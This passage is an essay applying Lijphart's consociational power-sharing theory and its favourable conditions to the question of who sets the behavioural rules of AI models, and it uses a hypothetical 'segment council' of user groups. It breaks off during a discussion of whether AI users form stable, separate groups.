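# Do Lijphart's favourable conditions for consociational democracy hold for setting the norms of AI systems?

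## What is consociational democracy, and what would it mean for AI norms?

In a consociational democracy, which political scientists also call power-sharing, the leaders of all the main groups in a divided society govern together. Arend Lijphart developed the standard form of the theory in the late 1960s from a handful of small European countries, and constitution-makers later drew on it in South Africa and Northern Ireland. The theory pairs four institutions with a list of favourable conditions, which are background facts that make power-sharing more likely to succeed but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

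Companies that train AI models face a similar problem. Each company writes one set of rules for its model's behaviour, and the people who use the model disagree about those rules, often along old religious and political lines. Power-sharing is one possible answer, and Lijphart's conditions are one way to judge whether it could work.

### The puzzle of the stable divided countries

In the 1950s and 1960s most political scientists expected deeply divided democracies to be unstable. *State formation, parties and democracy*, a collection of Hans Daalder's essays, explains that they thought divisions stayed mild when they cut across one another and turned into conflict when they reinforced one another. For example, a Catholic worker who sides with Protestant workers over wages has a reason to keep religious quarrels within bounds. But if all the workers are Catholic and all the employers Protestant,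 every wage dispute is also a religious one.

Gabriel Almond's influential typology of 1956 put Britain and the United States in one class of Western democracy and France, Germany and Italy in another. He put Scandinavia and the Low Countries in a third class, which he did not name or describe in detail. Lijphart's research note *Consociational Democracy* (1969) set out to refine this typology, which some countries did not fit. The Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland and Austria had sharp divisions of religion, ideology or language, yet their democracies worked.

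Lijphart explained this by how leaders behaved. According to Andeweg's *Lijphart versus Lijphart* (2001), Lijphart classified democracies by whether the population's political culture was homogeneous or fragmented and whether the leaders competed or cooperated. When the population was fragmented, competition between leaders led to the instability that everyone expected, while cooperation led to consociational democracy.

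Lijphart (2012), in *The Consensus Model of Democracy*, accepts that majority rule can be fair when parties take turns in office, or when their positions are so close that losing matters little. Neither condition holds in a society split into separate communities with fixed loyalties, so ordinary majority rule will not do there. In Northern Ireland, the Protestant majority's Unionist party won every election and formed every government from 1921 to 1972, and by the end of that period there was civil war.

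Lijphart (2002), in *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, credits the economist Arthur Lewis with reaching this conclusion first. In 1965 Lewis recommended inclusive coalitions, proportional elections and federalism for West Africa. He deduced the model from what divided societies seemed to need and cited no working example, whereas the theory's other founders observed it already in use in Europe and Lebanon. Anyone who designs power-sharing for AI must also reason from apparent needs, without a working example.

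### Four institutions, as Belgium runs them

Lijphart defines consociational democracy by four institutions, and he regards Belgium as the most thorough example. The groups that share power, called segments, are the lasting communities, such as religious or language communities, into which a divided society is organised.

A grand coalition is a governing body that includes the leaders of every significant segment. Since 1970, a formal rule has required Belgium's cabinet to contain equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister. Knappskog points out in *Consociationalism* that Catholics, Socialists and Liberals have all governed together only in exceptional cases. Belgium's coalitions are therefore grand only across the language division, while these three groups compete for places in government.

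The mutual veto is the right of each segment to block decisions that affect its vital interests. In Belgium, a law on the powers of the regions and language communities needs a two-thirds majority in each house of parliament and a majority within each language group in each house, so the French-speaking minority can block it alone. A weaker device lets three-quarters of a language group suspend a bill for a month and send it back to the government.

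Proportionality means sharing out seats, posts and money according to the size of the segments. Belgium elects its parliament by proportional representation. Its half-and-half cabinet gives French-speakers more than their share, and Knappskog treats such over-representation as an extension of proportionality, one that protects the minority when there are only two segments. Yes-or-no questions have no proportional answer, so leaders bundle several into a package, usually in secret, that gives each side something it wants.

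Segmental autonomy is each segment's right to run the affairs that concern only itself. Belgium has three territorial regions and, overlapping them, three cultural communities (Flemish, French and German-speaking). It has both because no border could separate French and Dutch speakers in Brussels, a mostly French-speaking city surrounded by Dutch-speaking areas. AI users are at least as mixed as the people of Brussels, so any autonomy for their groups would also have to attach to people rather than territory.

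### What the developers write down, and why people quarrel over it

A behaviour document is a written statement of how an AI model should act, produced by the model's developer, the company that trains it. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. The document takes effect through training. A model first learns to predict words from a very large body of text. The developer then fine-tunes it. In this stage, human raters or another AI model compare possible answers against the written rules, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The model's behaviour never matches the document perfectly, but changing a sentence in the document can shift the model's answers for everyone who uses it. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) class this fine-tuning with the decisions of legislators and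 medical review boards, since all of them settle which options a society will tolerate.

Some of the rules are plainly contentious. Anthropic's first constitution, published in 2023 and since replaced, included a principle favouring the answer least likely to offend people from a non-Western cultural tradition. A believer may welcome that principle, but someone who has left the same tradition may want the criticism it discourages. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, the model should by default give balanced information on divisive political questions and withhold its own opinion. People who regard abortion as killing and people who regard it as a basic right can both object that balance concedes too much to the other side. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec allowed erotic writing only in limited contexts, which some users find prudish and others lax.

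In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley quotes rough American figures from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind: 40 per cent think trans rights are moving too quickly, 30 per cent would make abortion illegal, and slightly more than that oppose gay marriage. The worldwide spread is presumably wider. Masley infers that models would become much more conservative if the public voted on their values, and he does not want such a vote. He argues that democracy at its best gives people with very different beliefs control and veto points, so that no majority can impose its idea of the good life. Lijphart objects to majority rule on similar grounds, but Masley draws a different conclusion. He sees no reason why a private product should represent the will of the majority, and he does not suggest replacing the vote with a body of group leaders.

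### A hypothetical segment council

Suppose a developer agreed to change its behaviour document only with the joint consent of the leaders of its user groups, meeting as a "segment council". In this thought experiment, 40 per cent of users are secular, 30 per cent Christian, 20 per cent Muslim and 10 per cent Hindu. Real users may not sort themselves this way at all.

The council is the grand coalition. All four groups' leaders sit on it, and none of them can shut out another for holding offensive views. This kind of inclusion is hard to maintain. Google set up an outside ethics board of nine members, with no legal power to block anything, and included the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In Suleyman's account, campaigners pressed the other members to leave; three did, then the Heritage president left too, and the board ended within a week.

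Under proportionality, a council of twenty would have eight secular delegates, six Christians, four Muslims and two Hindus. The same ratio could apply to hiring the people who rate the model's answers, a job as influential here as a civil service post is in Belgium. The mutual veto would let the delegates of any segment block a change that affected its vital interests. Segmental autonomy would leave some matters to a single group. For example, Muslim delegates might write the guidance on how the model explains Islamic dietary law to users who ask for religious advice.

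Suppose the document in force requires the model to set out the main religious and secular positions, without taking a side, when a user asks whether same-sex relationships are wrong. The council's secular delegates propose that the model should instead say plainly that such relationships are not wrong. The developer's staff draft the wording and train a trial version so that the delegates can read its answers. Eight secular and three Christian delegates vote in favour. That is eleven of twenty, so the new text would take effect under majority rule.

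The Muslim delegates then declare a vital interest, arguing that the model would be teaching their children that their religion is mistaken. The proposal goes back to its drafters for a month, following the Belgian pattern. Theorists disagree about whether a declaration should be enough. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) proposes that a veto should pass a test of public reason, which roughly means that the group must offer grounds that people outside it could recognise as reasons. An appeal to scripture would probably fail, but the argument that a tool for people of every faith should not rule on the truth of one of them has a better chance. Someone has to judge whether the test is met, and the choice of judge is also contentious.

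During the month, the leaders bargain. The secular side might withdraw its proposal in return for a firm rule that the model helps a gay user in distress without moral comment. Or the council might grant autonomy on the question, letting each segment choose the answer for users who have picked its version of the model, though that wouldn't settle what the model tells everyone else. If neither deal succeeds, the veto stands and the old text remains.

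In this example, the council can fall back on an old text. If the document has no rule on a subject and a proposed one is vetoed, the model will still answer in whatever way the rest of its training inclines it. A parliament has no exact equivalent of this. The council would therefore need an agreed fallback. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one for AI chips that enforce rules on their own use, in which a chip reverts to a stricter baseline ruleset when its current rules expire.

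### Has anyone proposed this?

No published proposal appears to give the leaders of lasting user groups a veto over a behaviour document, though several come close in different ways.

Only Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, use Lijphart's vocabulary, though they take "consociation" mainly from the seventeenth-century jurist Johannes Althusius and mention Lijphart in a note. They want tribal governments, municipalities and tenant councils in the United States to be able to authorise or refuse AI systems that public bodies use within their domains. This is closer to segmental autonomy than to a mutual veto, since a tribe that refuses a system for itself does not block its use elsewhere. These communities also already exist in law. Mei and Broyde leave open on what basis churches, unions or school boards would qualify, and the same question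 would arise for nearly every group on a segment council.

In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose giving stakeholder groups formal decision-making power over high-risk AI applications, including access to appeals and a veto over systems that affect everyone. But they sort people largely by role (engineers, academics, elected representatives, industry, affected communities and so on), so a Catholic engineer and an atheist engineer would fall in the same category. They concede that they have no clear method for identifying and legitimising community representatives.

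The LessWrong post *The Worst Form Of Government (Except For Everything Else We've Tried)* describes a formula very like Lijphart's, without citing him, in which each major faction has a de facto veto and votes democratically within itself. The post also recommends this for company boards, briefly mentioning OpenAI. That recommendation concerns control of an organisation and does not address the rules of a model.

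Dong and colleagues, who include evaluations of ethical AI among their test data, give the most exact treatment of minority blocking. In their basic rule, a coalition of *s* voters out of *n* can block an option if every member disapproves of it and prefers more than a fraction 1 − *s*/*n* of all the options to it. Suppose the imaginary council's users had ten candidate wordings to consider. The Muslim fifth would all have to prefer more than eight wordings to the one they wanted to block, so they could block only a wording they all ranked last. The Hindu tenth could block nothing, because they would have to prefer more than nine wordings to it and there are only nine others.

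Lijphart's mutual veto is far stronger, because the smallest segment can block as much as the largest. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that blocking power in proportion to size is the most a rule can grant without risking that every option is blocked. A segment council would exceed that limit and have to rely on its leaders' restraint. Unlike Lijphart's veto, Dong and colleagues' rule does not need segments, because its coalitions form anew around each option and have no leaders or permanent members.

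Other proposals give the veto to states or institutions. The paper on AI chips considers giving every major state a veto over changes to the chips' rules, and suggests that the power to halt development might be a merit, given what is at stake for everyone. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws on nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls to argue that a veto must be binding and must apply at a definite decision point. For a behaviour document, the natural point would be just before a new text is used in training, because an objection after release cannot change the answers already given.

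The main alternative to all of these is to consult individuals. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that a representative body of 100 randomly selected citizens choose a few acceptable model constitutions, and that federal contracts depend on using one of them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) treats equality among the participants in a decision as the core of democracy, and cites Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums as trials of public input. Participants in such schemes speak for themselves, whereas a consociation needs leaders who can speak for others and get them to keep to a bargain.

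### The same institutions, different fates

Describing a segment council with all four institutions took a few paragraphs, and a developer could copy them into its charter about as easily. The record among states suggests that this would settle little about whether the council would work. Wolff and Cordell's *Power sharing* lists eight classic cases that had the four institutions to a greater or lesser degree. The institutions brought long periods of stability in Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium, but not in Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji or Malaysia. Cyprus adopted power-sharing in 1960, according to Lijphart (1998), and the arrangement collapsed within a few years. The Swiss still fill their seven-member federal cabinet from all the large parties and, by custom, from the main language groups.

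Lijphart attributes much of this difference to the conditions around the institutions. He thinks determined leaders may succeed without favourable conditions, and that quarrelsome leaders may fail even when they have them, so he does not claim that the conditions decide the outcome. But on Knappskog's reading of the theory, a country with a consociational constitution but none of the favourable conditions is unlikely to avoid decline.

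## What conditions did Lijphart list, and do they predict success?

Lijphart changed his list of favourable conditions several times before settling on nine in *Power-Sharing in South Africa* (1985). The best-known earlier version is in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). Since then scholars have mentioned the conditions far more often than they have tested them. The few comparisons across cases suggest that power-sharing has serious difficulty where almost none of the conditions hold, but they do not show how much each condition matters.

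### The lists of 1977 and 1985

Both Knappskog and *What Do We Know about Power Sharing after 50 Years?* (Farag, Jung and colleagues, 2022) summarise Lijphart's reasons for his conditions. Most of the conditions he listed in 1985 have a counterpart in his 1977 list, often under a broader heading.

| 1985 list | 1977 list | Why it should help |
|---|---|---|
| No majority segment | Balance of power | A majority tends to dominate rather than cooperate |
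| Segments of equal size | Balance of power | No segment can hope to rule the others alone |
| Small number of segments | Balance of power | Bargaining gets harder as more groups take part |
| Small population | Small size of the country | Leaders know one another and have less to decide |
| External threats | Small size of the country (in part) | A danger to all the segments draws them together |
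| Overarching loyalties | Overarching loyalties | Attachment to the whole country moderates conflicts |
| Socio-economic equality | No separate heading | Poorer segments have fewer grievances and richer ones less to fear |
| Geographical concentration of segments | Segmental isolation and federalism | Groups that live apart clash less and can govern themselves |
| Traditions of accommodation | Traditions of elite accommodation | Leaders have earlier compromises to follow |
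| Dropped | Multiparty system | Each segment has a party that can bargain for it |
| Dropped | Representative party system | Parties reflect every major division, so compromise becomes routine |
| Dropped | Cross-cutting divisions | Opponents on one question are allies on another |

The list grew mainly because Lijphart split balance of power into three conditions and small size into two. He dropped cross-cutting divisions and both conditions about parties. Socio-economic equality is the only new condition, and it has a precedent, since the balance Lijphart wanted in 1977 covered economic and cultural power as well as numbers.

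The loss of cross-cutting divisions as a favourable condition is surprising, because earlier political scientists had thought them a main source of democratic stability. According to Knappskog's summary, Adriano Pappalardo, who published the most detailed attack on the conditions in 1981, argued that such divisions can even obstruct power-sharing, because they are associated with loosely organised segments that are poorly represented by their leaders.

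In 1990 Lijphart ranked two conditions above the other seven: the absence of a majority segment, and rough socio-economic equality among the segments. In a chapter published in 2018, he still listed nine conditions and concentrated on those two. He had by then considered a tenth condition. After seeing heated debates about Maori rights in New Zealand in 1998, he suggested that power-sharing is easier when no group claims special rights as a country's original people, and he mentioned similar tensions in Malaysia and Fiji.

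Lijphart's nine conditions include a tradition of accommodation, which concerns what earlier leaders did, but not the willingness of today's leaders to cooperate. Farag and colleagues point out that the theory requires or simply assumes that today's leaders cooperate and can keep their followers' support.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Critics have attacked Lijphart's view that the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The political scientist Rinus van Schendelen (1984), in *The Views of Arend Lijphart and Collected Criticisms*, objected that on this view they are "conditions or not conditions at all". Anthony Mughan suspected that the link with success was imaginary. Pappalardo demanded that a real condition be present in every country concerned, but hardly any item on the list could meet that standard.

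In *De pacificatietheorie en haar critici*, a Dutch translation of a chapter from the South Africa book, Lijphart (1987) replies that nearly all knowledge in social science is probabilistic. He gives the example that young people are less likely to vote than older people, although some young people vote and some older people don't. Being young is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for not voting, but the two are still related. In the same way, he says, a tradition of accommodation makes success more likely.

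That answers van Schendelen's objection logically, but the evidence for Lijphart's conditions is weaker than the evidence about voting. Researchers can observe thousands of voters and estimate how much turnout rises with age. Lijphart had seven principal cases of power-sharing: Belgium, the Netherlands, Austria, Switzerland, Lebanon, Malaysia and Cyprus. Seven countries are too few to show how much each of the nine conditions raises the chance of success.

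Scholars don't even agree on which of the seven succeeded. Lijphart counts only Cyprus as a failure. He treats Lebanon as a success from 1943 to 1975 and blames the war that followed mainly on outside intervention, though he admits that the Lebanese arrangement had faults, such as a fixed ratio that kept a Christian majority in parliament after Muslims had come to outnumber Christians. He counts Malaysia as a success from 1955, apart from a temporary breakdown of democracy in 1969. But Wolff and Cordell put Lebanon and Malaysia among the countries where the institutions did not bring long periods of stability. Reclassifying two of the seven countries could change how important almost any condition appears.

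Lijphart says that all seven countries faced a common outside danger at crucial moments, and he takes this as support for counting external threats as a favourable condition. But the seven include Cyprus, where consociational democracy failed. If the danger was present there as well as in the successes, it cannot explain the difference between them.

The conditions also came partly from the cases they are meant to explain. Lijphart had described the Dutch settlement of 1917 as the leaders' response to dangerous divisions. Hans Daalder traced it to habits of compromise going back to the sixteenth century, which he thought had kept the divisions from becoming dangerous. According to Butenschøn (1985), in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, Lijphart answered this objection by adding earlier accommodation to his favourable conditions. He may have been right to add it, but Dutch success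 is not an independent test of a condition drawn from the Dutch case.

Lijphart admits that he worked mainly by induction, but replies that what matters is whether a proposition is true, however someone arrived at it. That is reasonable, but testing the proposition requires new cases, and some that critics have offered seem to count against his conditions. Knappskog cites Canada as a large country where power-sharing has worked moderately well, and Northern Ireland, Sri Lanka and Fiji as small places where it has not. Lijphart can call these exceptions to a general tendency, but with so few cases, it is hard to say how many exceptions he could allow before there was no tendency left.

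### A list that kept changing

Knappskog lists eight conditions in Lijphart's 1977 book, Lijphart later said there were nine, and Ian Lustick counted six or seven. Lustick (1997) explains part of the discrepancy in a footnote to *Lijphart, Lakatos, and Consociationalism*. The pages that Lijphart cites for his nine conditions have nine subheadings, but one of them is cross-cutting divisions, which Lijphart said in 1985 was not a favourable condition. Farag and colleagues report that Bogaards (1998), in *The favourable factors for consociational democracy*, counted fourteen different conditions across Lijphart's lists from 1968 to 1985, with only four common to all of them.

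Lustick also argues that Lijphart responded to serious criticism by giving up ordinary standards of social science for an "impressionistic" approach, which kept the theory attractive and widely applicable but made it less precise. The paper's title refers to Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who studied how scientific research programmes develop. Lustick thinks Lijphart's programme came to rely more on its supporters' political and rhetorical skill than on evidence. He also notes that in 1975 Lijphart judged Northern Ireland unsuitable for power-sharing and recommended partition.

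Lijphart replied in 2002 that he did not settle on a final list until 1985. That list has nine numbered conditions, and he could not see why Lustick found them hard to count. He considered the earlier changes refinements and argued that a theorist should not be accused of inconsistency for learning from criticism.

Lijphart conceded more to his critics on measurement. He agreed that they were at least partly right that he had not defined the key concepts precisely, but said that he and others had tried hard to do better and failed, and that the critics had offered no solution. He had particular doubts about the effective number of ethnic groups, a count that gives large groups more weight than small ones. One study that used it gave Luxembourg 1.63 groups and India 1.72, as if the two countries were almost equally divided. The count does not measure how deep the divisions are or whether the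 groups have their own organisations.

Lijphart's answer settles how many conditions there have been since 1985, but the purpose of that year's revision is still a reason for caution. According to Knappskog, Lijphart revised the list mainly to show that power-sharing was a realistic option for a democratic South Africa. Belgium, his model case, scores no better than South Africa on the revised list, because it has a majority segment and lacks strong overarching loyalties. This made Lijphart optimistic about South Africa, but Knappskog remarks that one could as easily become pessimistic about Belgium.

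Later events do not settle which reading was better. South Africa did adopt a power-sharing constitution in 1994, and Lijphart says his model had a decisive influence on it. That might count as a successful forecast, but if he helped to shape the outcome, he did not simply predict it. Theodor Hanf thinks South Africa stopped being a consociational democracy after its permanent constitution of 1996, whereas Lijphart thinks it stayed mainly consociational.

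Knappskog reports a separate objection from Bogaards, that Lijphart's numerical scoring of countries assumes the conditions are equally important. Lijphart dropped that assumption in 1990, when he ranked two conditions above the rest. But his ranking doesn't include weights, so we cannot use it to judge whether a country with no majority segment and great inequality has better prospects than one with a large majority and four of the lesser conditions in its favour.

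### Structure or free choice

Bogaards traces the dispute to an unresolved conflict in the theory between structure and free choice. Structure means facts that leaders cannot easily change, such as the size of groups. Free choice means that leaders see the danger and decide to cooperate. Lijphart wants the theory to include both. If structure largely settles the outcome, the theory can predict which countries will succeed, but it has little to offer a country with bad conditions. If determined leaders can succeed anywhere, the theory can guide leaders in every country, but it can predict much less.

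When Lijphart gives advice, he leans towards the view that leaders can choose freely. Butenschøn quotes him telling political leaders in 1977 that they must become "consociational engineers", capable of constructive acts of free will. Daalder found it paradoxical to believe both that social divisions are explosive and that a few leaders can stop the explosion. Other scholars gave more weight to structure. Stein Rokkan, a Norwegian political scientist, thought it was no coincidence that the Dutch, Belgian and Swiss systems arose between Protestant northern Europe and the Catholic south, out of strong networks of independent cities. If he was right, this older history may have produced both the favourable conditions and the successful power-sharing, so a country that acquired the conditions in another way might not get the same result.

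In a prize lecture, Lijphart argued against choosing a single kind of explanation. In five examples from his own research, he found that cultural, structural, functional and rational-choice explanations each played a crucial part in at least one. His approach is reasonable for explaining past cases, but it gives little help to someone facing a new one, who needs to know in advance which explanation will apply.

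Bogaards proposes starting from the leaders and asking what affects their choices. The conditions then matter only through what leaders do. A small population, for example, would help only if leaders who know each other bargain differently. This gives each condition an effect that one could check. Pappalardo's critique reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, since he kept only two conditions as clearly favourable: segments that remain stable relative to one another, and leaders who dominate deferential and tightly organised followers. Neither is listed separately among Lijphart's nine conditions.

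### What 373 articles add up to

Farag and colleagues have made the broadest survey of the research on power-sharing. They searched three databases for English-language articles published between 1969 and 2018 and got 3,171 results. After they removed duplicates, book reviews, purely theoretical work and articles on other subjects, 373 remained. A researcher read each one in full and recorded 23 items of information, including the reported effects of power-sharing and any favourable conditions mentioned. The survey covers more than Lijphart's model because its definition of power-sharing includes any arrangement that stops one person or group from holding all critical power.

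Most of the articles (229) report positive effects, while 45 report negative effects and 19 report a mixture. Another 78 report no effects, mostly because they are about something else, such as how power-sharing began.

The results for individual conditions do not match Lijphart's ranking. Geographical concentration is linked to success in 79 articles, a tradition of accommodation in 65, a moderate number of groups (three to five) in 46, a strong national identity in 43, groups of equal size in 36, a small population in 33 and external threats in 23. Of the two conditions Lijphart ranked highest, the absence of a majority is linked to success in only 28 articles and socio-economic equality in 14, the fewest of any condition. Farag and colleagues question whether these two deserve a superior rank, but do not conclude that they are irrelevant.

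These counts are weak evidence about what makes power-sharing work. They record how often authors linked a condition to success, but not how often the same condition was present when power-sharing failed. If groups were geographically concentrated in eight of ten successes and also in eight of ten failures, concentration would make no difference, yet authors writing about the successes might still mention it often.

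The articles are also unevenly spread across countries. Northern Ireland appears in 81 of them and Bosnia in 47, while the Netherlands, where Lijphart's theory began, appears in 11. Ten articles about one country can add ten to a condition's total without adding a new case. The uneven spread may partly explain the low figure for having no majority. Northern Ireland long had a Protestant majority and Belgium has a Flemish one, so authors writing about power-sharing there could hardly credit its success to the absence of a majority.

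Only 20 of the 373 articles concentrate on the conditions, and all 20 study one case or a small number of cases. Authors also tend to name several conditions together. John Nagle, for example, attributes the survival of Lebanese power-sharing to the lack of a majority, groups of equal size, a strong national identity and external dangers. His article can count towards the totals for four conditions, but those totals don't show whether any one of them would have been enough alone.

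Farag and colleagues warn that journals may favour positive findings, and that by leaving out books they omitted some classic works, including Lijphart's 1977 book. They estimate that their coding is 90 to 95 per cent reliable, but they kept no record of how often two coders agreed. They calculated the higher figure from the 18 articles out of 391 that they first accepted and later excluded, so it reflects decisions about which articles belonged in the survey and is little evidence of whether two readers would find the same favourable conditions in an article.

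### Six attempts in Europe

Comparing cases has an advantage over counting articles about success because it can include failures. Schneckener (2000), in *Making Power-Sharing Work*, compared six European attempts to settle ethnic conflicts: two successes, two failures and two recent settlements whose outcome was still open. Northern Ireland appears twice, for the short-lived government of 1973–74 and for the agreement of 1998. Another case is South Tyrol, an Italian province with a German-speaking majority.

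Schneckener took eleven conditions from the literature, so his list overlaps with Lijphart's without being the same. Six are structural:

- a balance between the groups
- small economic differences
- territorial separation
- a common loyalty
- cross-cutting divisions
- a moderate number of parties within each group

The other five concern the people involved:

- leaders who can win their followers' support
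- acceptance of the agreed status quo
- a tradition of compromise
- participation by all relevant groups
- a settlement that the groups worked out themselves

He rated each condition on a four-step scale and counted it as met if it held fully or to a large extent.

| Attempt | Structural conditions met, of 6 | Conditions about people met, of 5 | Outcome as of 2000 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Belgium, since 1970 | 6 | 5 | Success |
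| South Tyrol, since 1972 | 3 | 5 | Success |
| Northern Ireland, 1998 | 2 | 3 | Open |
| Bosnia, 1995 | 3 | 0 | Open |
| Northern Ireland, 1973–74 | 0 | 0 | Failure |
| Cyprus, 1960–63 | 0 | 0 | Failure |

Schneckener concludes that the conditions about people seem to matter more than the structural ones. South Tyrol met only half of the structural conditions but all five about people, and it succeeded. Bosnia met the same number of structural conditions but none of those about people, and he thought its prospects poor. Northern Ireland's prospects looked better in 1998 than in 1973 mainly because more groups had joined the talks, the parties had worked out the settlement for themselves, and leaders had more support for it.

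Some of these conditions come close to describing success itself. Schneckener defines success as reaching a solution and sustaining it, and one of his conditions is that the parties accept the solution and do not try to overturn it. A solution they accept will tend to last. Someone judging a new arrangement usually can't know beforehand whether the parties will keep accepting it, though the relative size of the groups is easier to establish, so the conditions that best fit past outcomes may be the least useful for forecasting.

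The comparison also can't separate the effect of one condition from another, because it has eleven conditions and only four settled outcomes. Schneckener acknowledges that the conditions reinforce each other, and regards their combined effect as decisive. He also scored the cases after he knew which had succeeded and which had failed, and Belgium shows how much the scores depend on judgement. He gives it full marks on balance and common loyalty, the two conditions on which it does badly on Lijphart's 1985 list. Lijphart counts the Flemings as a majority segment because they are about 60 per cent of the population, while Schneckener holds that their minority position in Brussels restores a rough balance.

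The ratings for loyalty are also hard to reconcile. Pappalardo thought nationalism was weaker in Belgium than in any other European country, but Schneckener points to widespread respect for the Crown on both sides of the language border. Knappskog reports 1995 polls in which 52 per cent of Flemings and 65 per cent of Walloons identified primarily with Belgium. Those figures could support either view, depending on how strong a loyalty has to be.

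Schneckener expected Northern Ireland to do better than Bosnia, the other open case. In the articles that Farag and colleagues coded, positive effects of power-sharing outnumber negative ones by 50 to 4 for Northern Ireland and by 22 to 12 for Bosnia. This fits his forecast, though counting articles is a rough way to test it. Still, Bosnia did not collapse as Cyprus had. Researchers credit power-sharing in Bosnia with peace and stability, but also blame it for stalemate and deeper ethnic divisions.

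Bosnia had outside support that Lijphart's nine conditions do not cover. Schneckener describes the international troops that guaranteed security and the High Representative with far-reaching powers over the civil side of the settlement. McGarry (2019), in *Classical Consociational Theory and Recent Consociational Performance*, argues that Lijphart's classical account, based largely on four western European countries, needs external, security and self-determination dimensions added to explain newer cases. Schneckener's cases suggest why all three are needed. Greece and Turkey were powerful outside patrons in Cyprus. A dispute over when armed groups should give up their weapons held up the Northern Irish settlement of 1998. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece and many Turkish Cypriots wanted partition, so the two sides did not agree that they should share a state.

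McGarry's additions weaken the claim that the 1985 list is complete. The original countries had settled borders and no rival armies at home, so nobody studying them would have noticed that these things mattered. Power-sharing in a company could likewise depend on something that nobody has listed because every state has it.

### Scoring a new case

A very low score is the most informative result. Schneckener found no condition met in two attempts, and both collapsed, Cyprus after about three years and Northern Ireland within months. This is a reason for pessimism about any arrangement that meets almost none of the conditions, although two collapses in places with recent political violence are weak evidence for a general rule. Middling scores are much harder to interpret because the conditions have no agreed weights, so three favourable and three unfavourable ones do not imply an even chance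 of success.

The list is more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting success, and people can fix some of those weaknesses. Between its two attempts at power-sharing in Northern Ireland, the British government narrowed the economic gap between Catholics and Protestants through employment and education reforms, and Schneckener thinks this may have helped the later agreement. Similarly, if some groups on a segment council lacked technical expertise, a developer could, for instance, pay for their advisers.

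It also matters whether the aim is to start power-sharing or to maintain it. Knappskog reports Bogaards's complaint that Lijphart never discusses how the conditions for the two are related. The difference could be large for an AI developer, which might readily set up a segment council while the groups had no serious quarrel, then find that the council could not survive its first important veto.

A segment council could score well on some conditions simply because of how it was designed. Flemings and French-speakers existed as groups before political scientists scored Belgium, but the council's designers would have to decide which users belong together. They might choose four groups of about equal size. The council would then score well on number and balance, even if its users felt no attachment to the groups and did not regard the delegates as their leaders.

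None of the comparisons includes anything like a company with users around the world. Farag and colleagues left out articles about transnational arrangements, such as those that treat the European Union as a single case, because they were studying groups within a society. For AI norm-setting, we therefore have to rely on the reason behind each condition. Some reasons carry over easily. Bargaining over a behaviour document would probably get harder as the number of groups grew, as it does in a cabinet. Other reasons depend on territory. Geographical concentration helps states partly because a group that lives together can run its own region, and a model's users have no region to run. Unless another kind of separation could serve the same purpose, that condition is undefined for AI rather than unfavourable.

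## Do AI users form the stable, separate groups the theory needs?

Lijphart meant his theory for plural societies, in which people live in lasting groups with their own organisations. The users of a large AI model are not a plural society by the criteria he set out in 1981. They disagree a great deal about how a model should behave, but people disagree about this within every country, and hardly anyone belongs to a group as an AI user. The lack of a shared territory is a smaller obstacle. Dutch Catholics and Protestants often lived in the same towns but led separate lives, and a developer could partly imitate that separation by giving groups their own versions of a model.

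### Four tests of a plural society

Jürg Steiner, a Swiss political scientist, complained that nobody could tell which societies the theory covered. As Butenschøn recounts, Lijphart replied in 1981 by describing a completely plural society and proposing to place real societies on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. A completely plural society meets four criteria:

1. An observer can identify exactly the segments that make it up.
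2. An observer can state exactly how many people belong to each segment.
3. Political, social and economic organisations follow the boundaries between segments perfectly.
4. Support for each party hardly changes between elections, because people vote with their segment. In Lijphart's phrase, "an election is a segmental census".

Lijphart admitted in 2002 that he had never managed to put a number on how plural a society is, and had got no further than sorting societies into plural, semi-plural and non-plural ones. The political theorist Brian Barry argued that even Switzerland, one of Lijphart's classic cases, is not plural, because its parties do not line up with its social divisions. AI users therefore don't need to meet all four criteria in full, but they should come about as close as the countries the theory was built on.

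Identifying the segments is difficult because AI users can be divided by religion, language, nationality, politics, age or occupation, and each division would produce a different council. A developer can usually tell what language a user writes in and roughly where they are. It does not know most users' religion or politics unless it asks or guesses, and many people would object to the guess. Language is therefore the easiest basis for a segment, but it may be a poor one. English-speaking users include Nigerian Pentecostals and Californian atheists, who are unlikely to agree about what a model should say on religion.

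People also need more than a shared characteristic to form a segment. Daalder (2011), in *The consociational democracy theme*, sets out four stages from the political scientist Eric Nordlinger. At first there are only social differences. People form a segment once they are aware of being alike and value it. They become a conflict group when many of them believe that their identity, values or interests clash with those of another segment, and they act politically on that belief. Finally, they build organisations for the struggle. Catholics and Muslims were segments long before AI existed, and in some countries they have been through all four stages. But as users of a model they have mostly not got beyond social differences, because someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet is not acting as a Catholic or a Muslim. This could change if churches or parties made a model's behaviour one of their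 causes.

Horowitz (2014), a long-standing critic of Lijphart, instead calls a society severely divided when divisions people are born into, such as ethnicity, matter more in its politics than other divisions. Many AI users live in such societies, but the users of a worldwide model have no common politics that one such division could dominate.

Even with agreed categories, someone would have to count the members. One person may have several accounts, a family may share one, and a business may use the model to serve customers who never learn its name. Because the count would determine each group's share of seats, some groups would have reason to dispute or prevent it. Lebanon has held no official census since 1932. Butenschøn explains that Christians knew a census would reveal a Muslim majority and threaten their constitutional privileges.

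AI users are furthest from the original cases on the third criterion. In the 1950s a Dutch Catholic could go to a Catholic school, read a Catholic newspaper, join a Catholic trade union and vote for the Catholic party. Stein Rokkan defined this kind of division by how closely a group's associations interlocked with its party. Churches and unions may take positions on AI, but a model's users have no such network as users. For many of them, an employer or a school chose the model.

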